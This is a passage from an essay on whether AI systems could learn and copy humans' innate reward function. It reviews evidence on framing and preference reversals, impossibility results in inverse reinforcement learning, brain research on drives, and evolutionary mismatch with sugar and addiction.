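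This finding has held up well. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, tested a version of the problem on 102,830 people during the COVID-19 pandemic and found the effect in all 49 countries studied. The average effect was smaller than in the original study but still substantial, about as large as the difference between 65 and 35 percent.

FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists four replications of the 1981 paper, all as successes. That count is slightly generous, since one of them studied how much people value information they already own. Two others were very large collaborations between laboratories. One reproduced the disease result. The other used another problem from the 1981 paper, in which a shopper can save money by travelling to a different branch. Of 7,228 people, 49 percent would make the trip when the discount was on a cheap item and 32 percent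 when it was on a costly one, though the saving was the same.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the framing effect in the disease problem persists when both options are described in full. Critics have wondered whether the problem's wording misleads people, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them survive too.

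According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser concluded from such results that our behaviour is often determined by how someone frames our options rather than by our wanting a particular state of affairs. That conclusion is stronger than the results support. If 65 percent of people take the certain option in one frame and 35 percent in the other, the wording could be changing the minds of as few as 30 percent. Everyone presumably wants fewer deaths in both frames, and the wording changes how they weigh certainty against risk.

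### Anchored prices and switched photographs

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number can affect what people will pay. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then named the most they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

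The students still consistently offered more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball, whatever their numbers were. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". People seem to know which of two similar things is worth more without knowing what either is worth in dollars.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very little anchoring in 2012. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a related experiment, in which people name the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Across 53 studies, anchors correlate moderately with stated prices and affect buyers more than sellers. So arbitrary numbers probably do influence prices, but they are unlikely to triple what people will pay.

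Choice blindness casts doubt on whether people know why they choose what they do. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In 3 of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

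The same group later got similar results with shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. In another experiment, people who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again, so an explanation made up on the spot can change later preferences.

Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took the experiment with faces as evidence that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong. That seems right for a quick choice between two strangers' faces, where little depends on the answer. But parents would notice if their child were swapped for another. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reasons people give are unreliable than that people lack preferences.

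### Moral judgments over two weeks

Kyle Boerstler and his colleagues (2024) tested whether people's moral judgments are stable. They asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order varying. In the controversial cases, they changed their answers 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. They changed them more often when a case was difficult and when they took longer to decide.

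The link with difficulty suggests that most of these changes were noise, since few people change their moral views several times in two weeks. Comparing sessions could test this. If the changes are noise, answers from the first session should match those from the tenth about as often as they match those from the second, whereas if people's values are drifting, answers should match less often as the gap between sessions grows.

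Some preferences change predictably over time. A person who wants lunch at noon no longer wants it at two o'clock, and nobody would call that irrational. Stuart Armstrong describes a harder case, in which someone does not want to live beyond a hundred but will, every year, want to survive until the next. Each wish is reasonable, and the person may hold both for decades, but they cannot both come true. Asking this person more often would not resolve the conflict, because both wishes are stable.

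### Limited computation

People's preferences may be inconsistent because they have stable values but limited time and attention, so they work out what they want using shortcuts that sometimes go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this approach, known as resource rationality, and give the example of habits, which save people the effort of planning every time. Tversky made a similar point about the cyclic preferences he found. He argued that before calling a shortcut irrational, we would have to compare the harm its errors do with the effort of avoiding them, and that most of the world is not designed to exploit those errors.

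Shubatt and Yang offer the best evidence for this reply. In their model, people have stable preferences but compare options imprecisely, especially when the comparison involves bigger trade-offs. When people have to price something that is hard to compare with money, they choose prices closer to the middle of the list they are given. A 19 percent chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with money, so people price it too high. But a 98 percent chance of $4.50 is almost the same as having $4.50, so they price it about right.

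If this is correct, changing the unit should remove the reversal. Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people. When people priced the bets in dollars, they valued the risky ones more highly, although they preferred the safe ones when choosing. Others stated each bet's value as a chance of winning $24, which is easier to compare with a risky bet. They valued the safe bets more highly, which matched people's choices. A second experiment, on delayed payments, had the same result, which Shubatt and Yang had predicted.

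This counts against a common complaint about resource rationality, that one can call any error efficient after the fact. It does not show that the underlying preferences are real, because the model assumes them. Still, it is hard to see why just changing the unit would make prices and choices agree if neither reflected anything stable.

### Preferences built on the spot

Many psychologists who study preference reversals think that people usually don't already have a preference when someone asks for it, and construct one in order to answer. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues) describes one account of how this works, in which framing effects arise from what people attend to and what comes to mind.

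Preferences that people construct can still rest on stable values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into three stages, in which a person judges the options by several standards, combines those judgments into an overall ranking where possible, and then acts on it. The judgments might be stable even if the way the person combines them is not.

The two bets from Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment show how. Score each bet by its chance of winning and by its prize as a fraction of $16, ignoring the losses. The safe bet scores 0.99 and 0.25, and the long shot scores 0.33 and 1. Let w be the weight that a person gives to the chance of winning, so that

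overall value = w × chance + (1 − w) × prize

If choosing draws attention to the odds, the weight on the odds, w, might be 0.7, and the safe bet scores 0.77 against 0.53 for the long shot. If pricing draws attention to the dollars, w might be 0.3, and the long shot scores 0.80 against 0.47 for the safe bet. The person likes good odds and big prizes just as much in both cases, and only the weight differs.

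Sometimes there may be no right way to weigh two values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If pressed for an answer, they might choose staying when asked on Monday and leaving when asked on Tuesday. An observer would record an inconsistency, but this could happen without any change or mistake in the person's values, because those values don't settle the choice.

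The evidence favours different replies in different cases. Limited computation explains the bets well, since changing the unit removes the reversal. It is a less convincing explanation for the disease problem, where the arithmetic is easy. The wording of that problem probably affects which considerations people attend to.

### Inconsistent choices and one reward function

None of these experiments refutes the premise that humans have a single reward function. They all measure a policy, or what people say about it, and a policy depends on the planner as well as the reward. A robot whose only reward is the money it wins could reverse its preference as the students did. If it priced each bet at half the prize but chose whichever bet was more likely to win, it would price the safe bet at $2 and the long shot at $8, then choose the safe bet.

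For the same reason, the experiments do not support the premise. A robot with one reward function for choosing and another for pricing could behave identically. Telling the two robots apart would require looking inside them or making assumptions about how they plan.

The experiments also provide little evidence about what is inborn. Nobody is born with an attitude to dollars, keyboards or the allocation of kidneys. The experiment with the unpleasant noise is the most relevant, since people may dislike some sounds from birth. But the anchor in that experiment affected how much money people demanded, and they may have disliked the noise just as much whatever number they had seen. A better test would keep the stimulus and the state of the body the same, change something irrelevant, and measure whether the brain's teaching signal changes. Even if the signal did change, that would not rule out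 an inborn rule, because on Byrnes's account the rule's inputs include learned expectations.

The results count more strongly against the hope that the right reward function would determine what people want. If engineers gave a machine a perfect copy of the human reward function and a planner that never makes mistakes, it would recommend the same programme for the disease problem however the problem was worded. Many people would disagree with the machine in at least one of the two versions, and the reward function alone would not determine whether they or the machine had made the mistake.

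## Whether a reward function can be recovered from behaviour or from the brain

The third premise is that researchers can identify the human reward function. People's behaviour is easy to observe, but it fits almost any reward function unless the observer knows how people plan. The brain is a more promising place to look, but researchers have mapped few of the relevant circuits.

### Working backwards from choices

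Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, assumes a planner and works back to the reward. If π is the observed policy and p the planner, the task is to solve

p(R) = π

for R. Engineers could simply train a machine to copy the policy, but the machine would then repeat people's mistakes and might fail in unfamiliar settings. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a reward function is usually much shorter than the policy. "Win the game" is shorter than a list of good moves for every position.

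Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose that a commuter can walk home through a park or take the bus, and that she always walks. Each row of this table would explain her choice:

| | Reward for walking | Reward for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the park | 1 | 0 |
| She dislikes the bus | 0 | −1 |
| She enjoys both, the park slightly more | 10 | 9 |
| She cares about neither | 0 | 0 |

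Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option is best. An observer can reduce the rest by watching her in other situations. Suppose a friend offers her a lift, which has a reward of 0. If she enjoys the park, she will still walk, but if she only dislikes the bus, she won't mind whether she walks or takes the lift. If she cared about neither the park nor the bus, she would be unlikely to walk every day.

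### When the planner is unknown

The commuter's choices are informative about her reward function because she always picks the best option. The experiments on framing and preference reversals suggest that real people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong show that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, because for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

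To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The commuter could love the bus and hate the park, and still walk home every day out of a habit that doesn't depend on either preference.

Some pairs of planner and reward fit any policy at all. Whatever a person does, an observer could describe them as

- a perfectly rational person, who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and whose reward is 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else;
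- a perfectly anti-rational person, who always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whose reward is −1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else; or
- a person who wants nothing, and follows a fixed script while every reward is 0.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

A machine that guesses wrong can do a lot of damage. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons for someone, and each button is worth between −1 and 1 to that person. At worst, it presses a button worth −1 when the other was worth 1, and so loses 2 compared with the best choice. A machine that always presses the left button risks losing 2. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing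 preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the same paper, prove more generally that whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

### A second slice of cake

At every party, a man eats a second slice of cake, has a stomach ache an hour later and says, "I shouldn't have eaten that." Most people would say he has a weak will. Suppose the taste is worth 1 to him, the stomach ache −3 and telling the truth 1, and he counts rewards an hour away at a fifth of their size. The slice then looks worth 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 to him, so he eats it, although its full value is 1 − 3 = −2.

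His behaviour also fits four other explanations, which would lead a helpful machine to treat him very differently:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Taste 1, ache −3, truth 1 | Counts later rewards at a fifth, takes the best option | Put the cake away |
| Weak will with the signs reversed | Taste −1, ache 3, truth −1 | Counts later rewards at a fifth, takes the worst option | Give him stomach aches |
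| He means to do all of it | 1 for eating the slice, 1 for the remark | Takes the highest immediate reward | Serve more cake and listen to him complain |
| He does all of it by mistake | −1 for eating the slice, −1 for the remark | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Stop him eating and stop him talking |
| He wants nothing | 0 for everything | Follows a script | Anything |

Mindermann and Armstrong find that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, favours the four explanations that seem absurd. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward.

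Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the man would ever do is a million bits long. Every explanation that fits has to reproduce the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The explanation that he wants nothing is hardly longer, because it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward. The explanation that he means to do all of it adds two instructions, one to give a reward of 1 for whatever the program does and one to take the highest reward. The explanation that his will is weak is probably much longer, because it also has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how bad each one is.

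Occam's razor also cannot reliably distinguish weak will from its exact opposite. Reversing the signs might make the explanation only two bits longer. Each extra bit normally halves an explanation's probability, so the machine would assign only four times as much probability to the man disliking stomach aches as to his seeking them.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with some evidence but no proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to give the exact size of each bias and account for details such as why arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular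 verdict on the man's cake would therefore contain information that is not in his behaviour. But the razor fails even if the conjecture is false, because a sensible explanation as short as the absurd ones would only tie with them.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of the man takes a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

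A commenter on Armstrong's post about the argument suggested penalising slow programs as well as long ones. A planner that looks for the highest reward has to run the program that predicts the man's behaviour once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner with access to the reward function's source code could recognise its form and run that program only once. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three explanations that fit any policy, but not artificial ones that split the complexity between planner and reward.

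### Assumptions about regret and rationality

People infer each other's wants all the time, and their inferences often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone.

One such assumption, about regret, is that embarrassment is usually a sign of having missed a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, goes red and looks at the floor. We can't tell from the behaviour alone what the contestant wanted, but with this assumption we can infer that they wanted to spell the word correctly. The assumption also makes simplicity useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most embarrassment means the same thing than to interpret each case separately.

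If the man with the cake meant to do all of it, he would have nothing to regret, so the assumption rules out that explanation. To rule out the explanation that he does all of it by mistake, we also need to assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Regret can also mislead us, since someone who grew up ashamed of eating may regret a harmless slice. And a machine that aimed to minimise expressions of regret could succeed by stopping people from expressing it.

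Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer a person's reward function from behaviour. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to refute any theory on which he always does what is worst for him. Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject one reward function, but a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The commenter answered that one test excludes a large class of reward functions. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are safe. Armstrong also said that nobody had stated the assumptions in enough detail to make the method work.

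The assumptions do work in small experiments. Owain Evans and his colleagues inferred simulated agents' preferences among vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops from the routes they took, even though some agents gave in to temptation when they passed a doughnut shop. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the method considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Even then, it could sometimes conclude only that either an agent's choices were very noisy or the agent did not foresee temptation.

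An observer also has to know how a person understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who would rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly believes is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is open will conclude that she prefers fast food.

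Rane and colleagues simulated this problem in three mazes. Walkers who did not know about the shortcuts could reach their favourite goal in only one maze. A program built on the assumption that they knew about the shortcuts wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that they preferred the other goal. A program that allowed for their ignorance identified the right goal, and 100 people who watched the same routes mostly did too. However, there were only two possible goals and two levels of knowledge. A program for inferring inborn drives would have to consider far more possibilities, and nobody could supply the right answer to check its results against.

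### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Engineers could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but Rohin Shah and his colleagues concluded in 2019 that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Any model of human planning will therefore probably be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors matter. They set aside the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong found by assuming that an observer with a perfect model of the person could infer the reward from behaviour. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is 0 when the two match.

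In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of how people choose can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose that people can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a machine infers from one person's choice of 0.8 that this person likes high settings. The inference could be wrong if people who like very low settings are also unusually prone to choosing from a tiny range around 0.8. They would seldom choose from so narrow a range, so the machine's model of them would be almost right, yet they would be far more likely than anyone else to choose exactly 0.8. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, one can construct a case like this for any set of observations, however small the error in the model. The squared error in the inferred reward can then be more than half the largest possible.

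They consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly where the machine happens to look. Under a further assumption, they prove a much more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model

Halving the error in the model then halves the upper bound on the error in the reward. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. The multiplier is 4 when c is 0.5 and 200 when c is 0.01.

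The assumption is, roughly, that if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive again. This holds for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, since making chocolate tastier will never make them switch to vanilla. But it fails in a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, and it could easily fail for people. For example, someone who finds alcohol unpleasant avoids bars and someone who likes it goes to them, but someone who likes it far too much may also avoid them.

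The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2AM|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]

where A is the number of available actions, M is the largest possible reward, and γ and γ′ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and an actual one of 0.8, the limit is 50. That guarantees almost nothing. A model that expected all five actions equally often from someone who always took the same one would have a divergence of only about 1.6.

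The experiments turned out much better than this limit suggests. In simulated mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more closely the model matched how these people played, the more accurate the inferred reward was. This is good evidence that better models of people help to recover their rewards. But the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, whereas a person's drives may involve thousands of unknowns.

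### Looking for the simplest rational explanation

Some researchers hope to avoid building a detailed model of human biases. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour by searching for the simplest combination of reward function and planner. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that this search will probably find one of the absurd explanations unless something excludes them.

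*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), by Vanessa Kosoy, describes a protocol meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. Kosoy has conjectured that there is a simple theory of imperfect rationality. Such a theory could exclude planners that ignore the reward or minimise it. It would not exclude the man who means to do everything he does, because he gets all the reward he can. To exclude him, the theory would also have to penalise long reward functions. A function that rewards whatever he does has to describe everything he does, whereas "enjoy food and avoid pain" is short.

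A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a similar combination of a simple reward and an effective planner, but noted that it tends to pick out things people pursue for the sake of something else. For example, "stay alive" is a very short reward function that most people's behaviour achieves extremely well, but people want to do other things with their lives.

There may also be more than one such theory. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that divides the agent into different parts but fits every possible observation equally well. Kosoy's conjecture could still be true if one of these competing theories were much simpler than the others, but nobody has shown that one is.

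### Confusing means with ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. They prove that even slightly confusing means with ends can have terrible results.

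Their example has three situations, which we can think of as everyday life, an airport queue and a holiday. Everyday life has a reward of 0, the queue −1 and the holiday 100. Someone who always tries to travel has a 1 in 100 chance of moving from everyday life to the queue at each step, then goes on holiday for one step and returns home. The average reward per step is

0.01 × (100 − 1) / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

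Suppose a machine observes how often people join airport queues and mistakenly gives the queue a reward of 5. Under that reward, travelling brings 0.01 × (100 + 5) / 1.02 ≈ 1.03 per step, but staying in the queue brings 5. The machine would therefore keep its owner in the queue forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

A common training method can cause this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and they consider what is likely to happen next as well as what happens in each clip. The method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, it then learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function. In a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, a program that learned its reward from people climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed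 there. The position was promising, so the program had learned to treat it as rewarding in itself.

The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and the means are easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues prove their strongest results only for the three-situation example, and they concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. But even harmless confusion is a problem for the transfer proposal. Adults mostly pursue things they have learned to value, so their behaviour is much better evidence of their value functions than of their inborn rewards. De Font-Reaulx likewise argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences, not the reward function that helped to produce them.

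De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. An observer can also ask why a person values something. He quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. That hatred of pain could well be inborn.

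This is a sensible way to predict what people want, but the theorem still applies. The method assumes that people's values fit together rationally given their beliefs, which is an assumption about the planner. The chain of reasons may also end before it reaches an innate value. If Sotala is right that people come to value learned concepts for their own sake, someone asked why they care about loyalty may have no further reason to give, though nobody is born with the concept.

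### Reading drives from the brain

Brain research might identify inborn rewards without inferring them from adult choices. Engineers would need to know which cells produce the brain's teaching signals, what activates those cells, and which learning circuits receive the signals. In Asterisk, Marblestone proposes looking for the thought assessors, which would connect learned ideas to the steering subsystem. Byrnes expects to find them mainly in and around the striatum. Researchers would have to work out which inborn reaction each assessor predicts and which patterns of thought trigger that prediction.

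Marblestone also suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. If one species is friendly to strangers and a close relative attacks them, the circuits that differ between them are good candidates for the cause of the difference in behaviour. This could save researchers a lot of work, because they would not have to understand everything the two brains have in common.

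Progress so far is mostly in animals. Researchers have a complete wiring map of the fruit fly brain and, as of 2026, detailed catalogues of the cell types in the mouse brain. They have found circuits for loneliness in the mouse hypothalamus, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has found one that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Researchers have found nothing comparable for human compassion. Marblestone expects that the mapping needed to test Byrnes's theory will require new research groups and take more than a few years.

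A wiring map shows only which brain cells connect. To recover a reward function, researchers would also have to record when the cells fire and test what changes when they activate or silence them. In mice, they often activate particular cells by genetically modifying them to respond to light, but doing this to healthy people just to map their drives would be unethical. Researchers may therefore have to infer much of the human reward function from other species, which is riskiest for the most distinctively human drives.

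### Whether the brain escapes the theorem

Armstrong's version of the argument applies even to observers who know a person's "internal brain wiring". He gives the example of an agent whose whole program is to press one button until someone presses a switch, then press another button until someone presses the switch again. The switch might force the agent away from the button it prefers, free it to press the one it wanted all along, or change which button it likes. An observer cannot tell from the program which of these is true.

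In a more encouraging example from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but someone who could read the process in Alice's brain that produced her decision could check whether it depended on the odds or on Bob's confidence.

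Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and brain cells aren't labelled. *Three anchorings number attitude and taste* nevertheless recommends a related way around the theorem, using the models that people have of themselves and each other. Two people who behaved identically could then still have different preferences because of what goes on inside them.

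The brain looks more like Alice than like the agent with the buttons, because it has parts that evaluate things and parts that learn from the result. An innate reward function affects what an animal learns, so researchers can look for it by experiment. They can activate a suspected reward signal just after an action and see whether the animal repeats the action more often, much as Steinberg's group tested dopamine in rats. They can also trace the signal back to the tongue or the skin to find what triggers it. If sugar triggers a signal that makes the man more likely to take cake in future, then sugar is rewarding to him in the relevant sense. That finding would rule out both the explanation that he wants nothing and the explanation that he dislikes the taste.

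The theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough to identify inborn drives, but it does not rule out finding them by studying the brain, where the remaining obstacles are practical. For example, a map of a single adult's brain would mix the inborn rule with whatever that person had learned. Researchers would have to compare many people, or look at the circuits before much learning had taken place.

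Even a complete map would not settle whether the man should have eaten the second slice. It might show that sugar is rewarding, that stomach aches are punishing, and that his brain gives little weight to aches an hour away. Calling that weight a mistake requires a standard of good planning, which is one of the normative assumptions. An engineer who only wants to copy the man's drives can ignore the question, but one building a machine to act on his behalf cannot, because the machine has to either offer him the cake or not.

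## Whether evolution tuned human rewards well enough to copy

Even if researchers can identify the human reward function, it may not be worth copying. Critics of this fourth premise argue that evolution tuned the function poorly. They could mean that a reward no longer promotes survival and reproduction, or that it fails to lead people to a good life. A reward can have the first fault without the second. For example, contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of sexual pleasure, but few people who use it think it makes their lives worse.

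### The taste for sugar

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped our ancestors does harm in new surroundings. The taste for sweet food is the standard example. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), newborns' facial expressions and sucking show that they prefer sweetness, which probably attracts them to breast milk. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) adds that when food was scarce, people with a strong sweet tooth were more likely to eat energy-rich food such as ripe fruit whenever they found it.

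The same taste does little damage where sugar is hard to get. *Oral health in transition* estimates that Hadza foragers living in the bush get 11 to 15 percent of their calories from honey and bee larvae. Yet *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* reports that obesity and diabetes are rare among the Hadza. In the UK, by contrast, only 9 percent of children and 19 percent of adults stay within the recommended limit for free sugars, which include added sugar, honey and fruit juice.

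Britain also shows how quickly people eat more sugar when they can. As postwar rationing ended, the average adult's sugar intake rose from 41 grams a day in early 1953 to about 80 grams by the third quarter of 1954, according to figures cited in *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Zheng and colleagues followed 63,433 people born around that time. Those exposed to rationing in the womb and for at least part of their first two years later developed cardiovascular disease at a rate about 20 percent lower than those conceived after it ended.

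Sugar may not explain all of that difference. *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment* (Cirillo, 2026) criticises a cancer study that relied on the same event. Households also ate 12.6 percent more fat and 8.8 percent more fruit and vegetables in the year after sugar rationing ended, and babies had probably been eating some sugar before then. Cirillo also points out that much of the rise in sugar consumption came before rationing officially ended in September 1953, because the government had already freed the sale of sweets and raised the sugar ration. This early rise weakens the medical conclusion, but it fits with people having wanted more sugar all along.

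Other evidence links sugar to disease. *Consumption of sugar sweetened beverages, artificially sweetened beverages, and fruit juice* (2015) estimates that, if sugary drinks cause type 2 diabetes, they would account for about 12 percent of new cases in the United States over ten years and about 5 percent in the UK.

A simple model explains how a useful reward can turn harmful without changing. Let x be the grams of sugar a person eats in a day, let the reward be x, and let the benefit to the body be

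B(x) = x − x²/100

These numbers are invented. The benefit rises until x reaches 50 and falls after that. At 40 grams, the reward is 40 and the benefit is 24. At 80 grams, the reward has doubled but the benefit has dropped to 16. If nobody can ever find more than 50 grams a day, every extra gram helps, and selection has no way to correct a reward that would be harmful at 80. (Real appetites fade as people fill up, but evidently not always soon enough.)

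Mismatch is probably only part of why people eat unhealthily. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* (2014) argues that past scarcity does not fully explain it, and considers whether gut microbes influence what people eat. The Hadza also differ from the British in many ways besides their access to sugar, including how much they walk.

Sugar may not be a very good example of evolutionary failure, either. Heart disease and type 2 diabetes mostly develop after people have had children, so a sweet tooth could ruin someone's health with little effect on their reproduction. For an engineer, who has no reason to care about reproduction, the greater worry is that the reward worked well only in the range of situations where it evolved. A machine's situation would differ from a forager's far more than a British supermarket shopper's does.

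### Wanting and liking

Even within one brain, the pull towards a reward can change without a matching change in the pleasure of getting it. The psychologist Kent Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". "Wanting" in his sense is a surge of motivation that a cue, such as the smell of a bakery, can trigger. It differs from a considered desire to buy bread.

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human infants do, so an experimenter can observe liking directly. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats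 never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever.

Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but they showed no sign of liking it more. Results in people are similar. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings.

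Liking seems to depend on a smaller and more fragile system than wanting does. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the rat brain and perhaps a cubic centimetre in the human brain. Injecting opioids or certain other chemicals into a hotspot can double or triple liking reactions to sweetness. Injecting dopamine there increases only wanting.

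Wanting can be very well tuned to the body's needs. In one experiment Berridge describes, rats learned that a metal lever predicted a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it before tasting the salt again. If they had relied on their memories of the salt, they would have stayed away, even though their bodies now needed it.

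In addiction, this system goes wrong. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for years, so a cue can trigger intense wanting long after withdrawal is over, even if the person no longer enjoys the drug much. They cite an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

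Many researchers give more weight to the distress of withdrawal, which Robinson and Berridge accept as one motive among several. But withdrawal is a weaker explanation for why people relapse months after the distress has passed. Not everyone who takes a drug becomes addicted. Robinson and Berridge say that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin do, and that under 4 percent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use.

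*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that the two diverge mostly when something artificial interferes with dopamine. This is a fair defence of the system under ordinary conditions, but refined drugs are part of the modern world, and an engineer building a copy would be interfering with the system on purpose. The engineer would also have to decide what to copy, because a machine that judged what is good for people by what they want most would give an addict more of the drug.

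### Butlin's test of a good life

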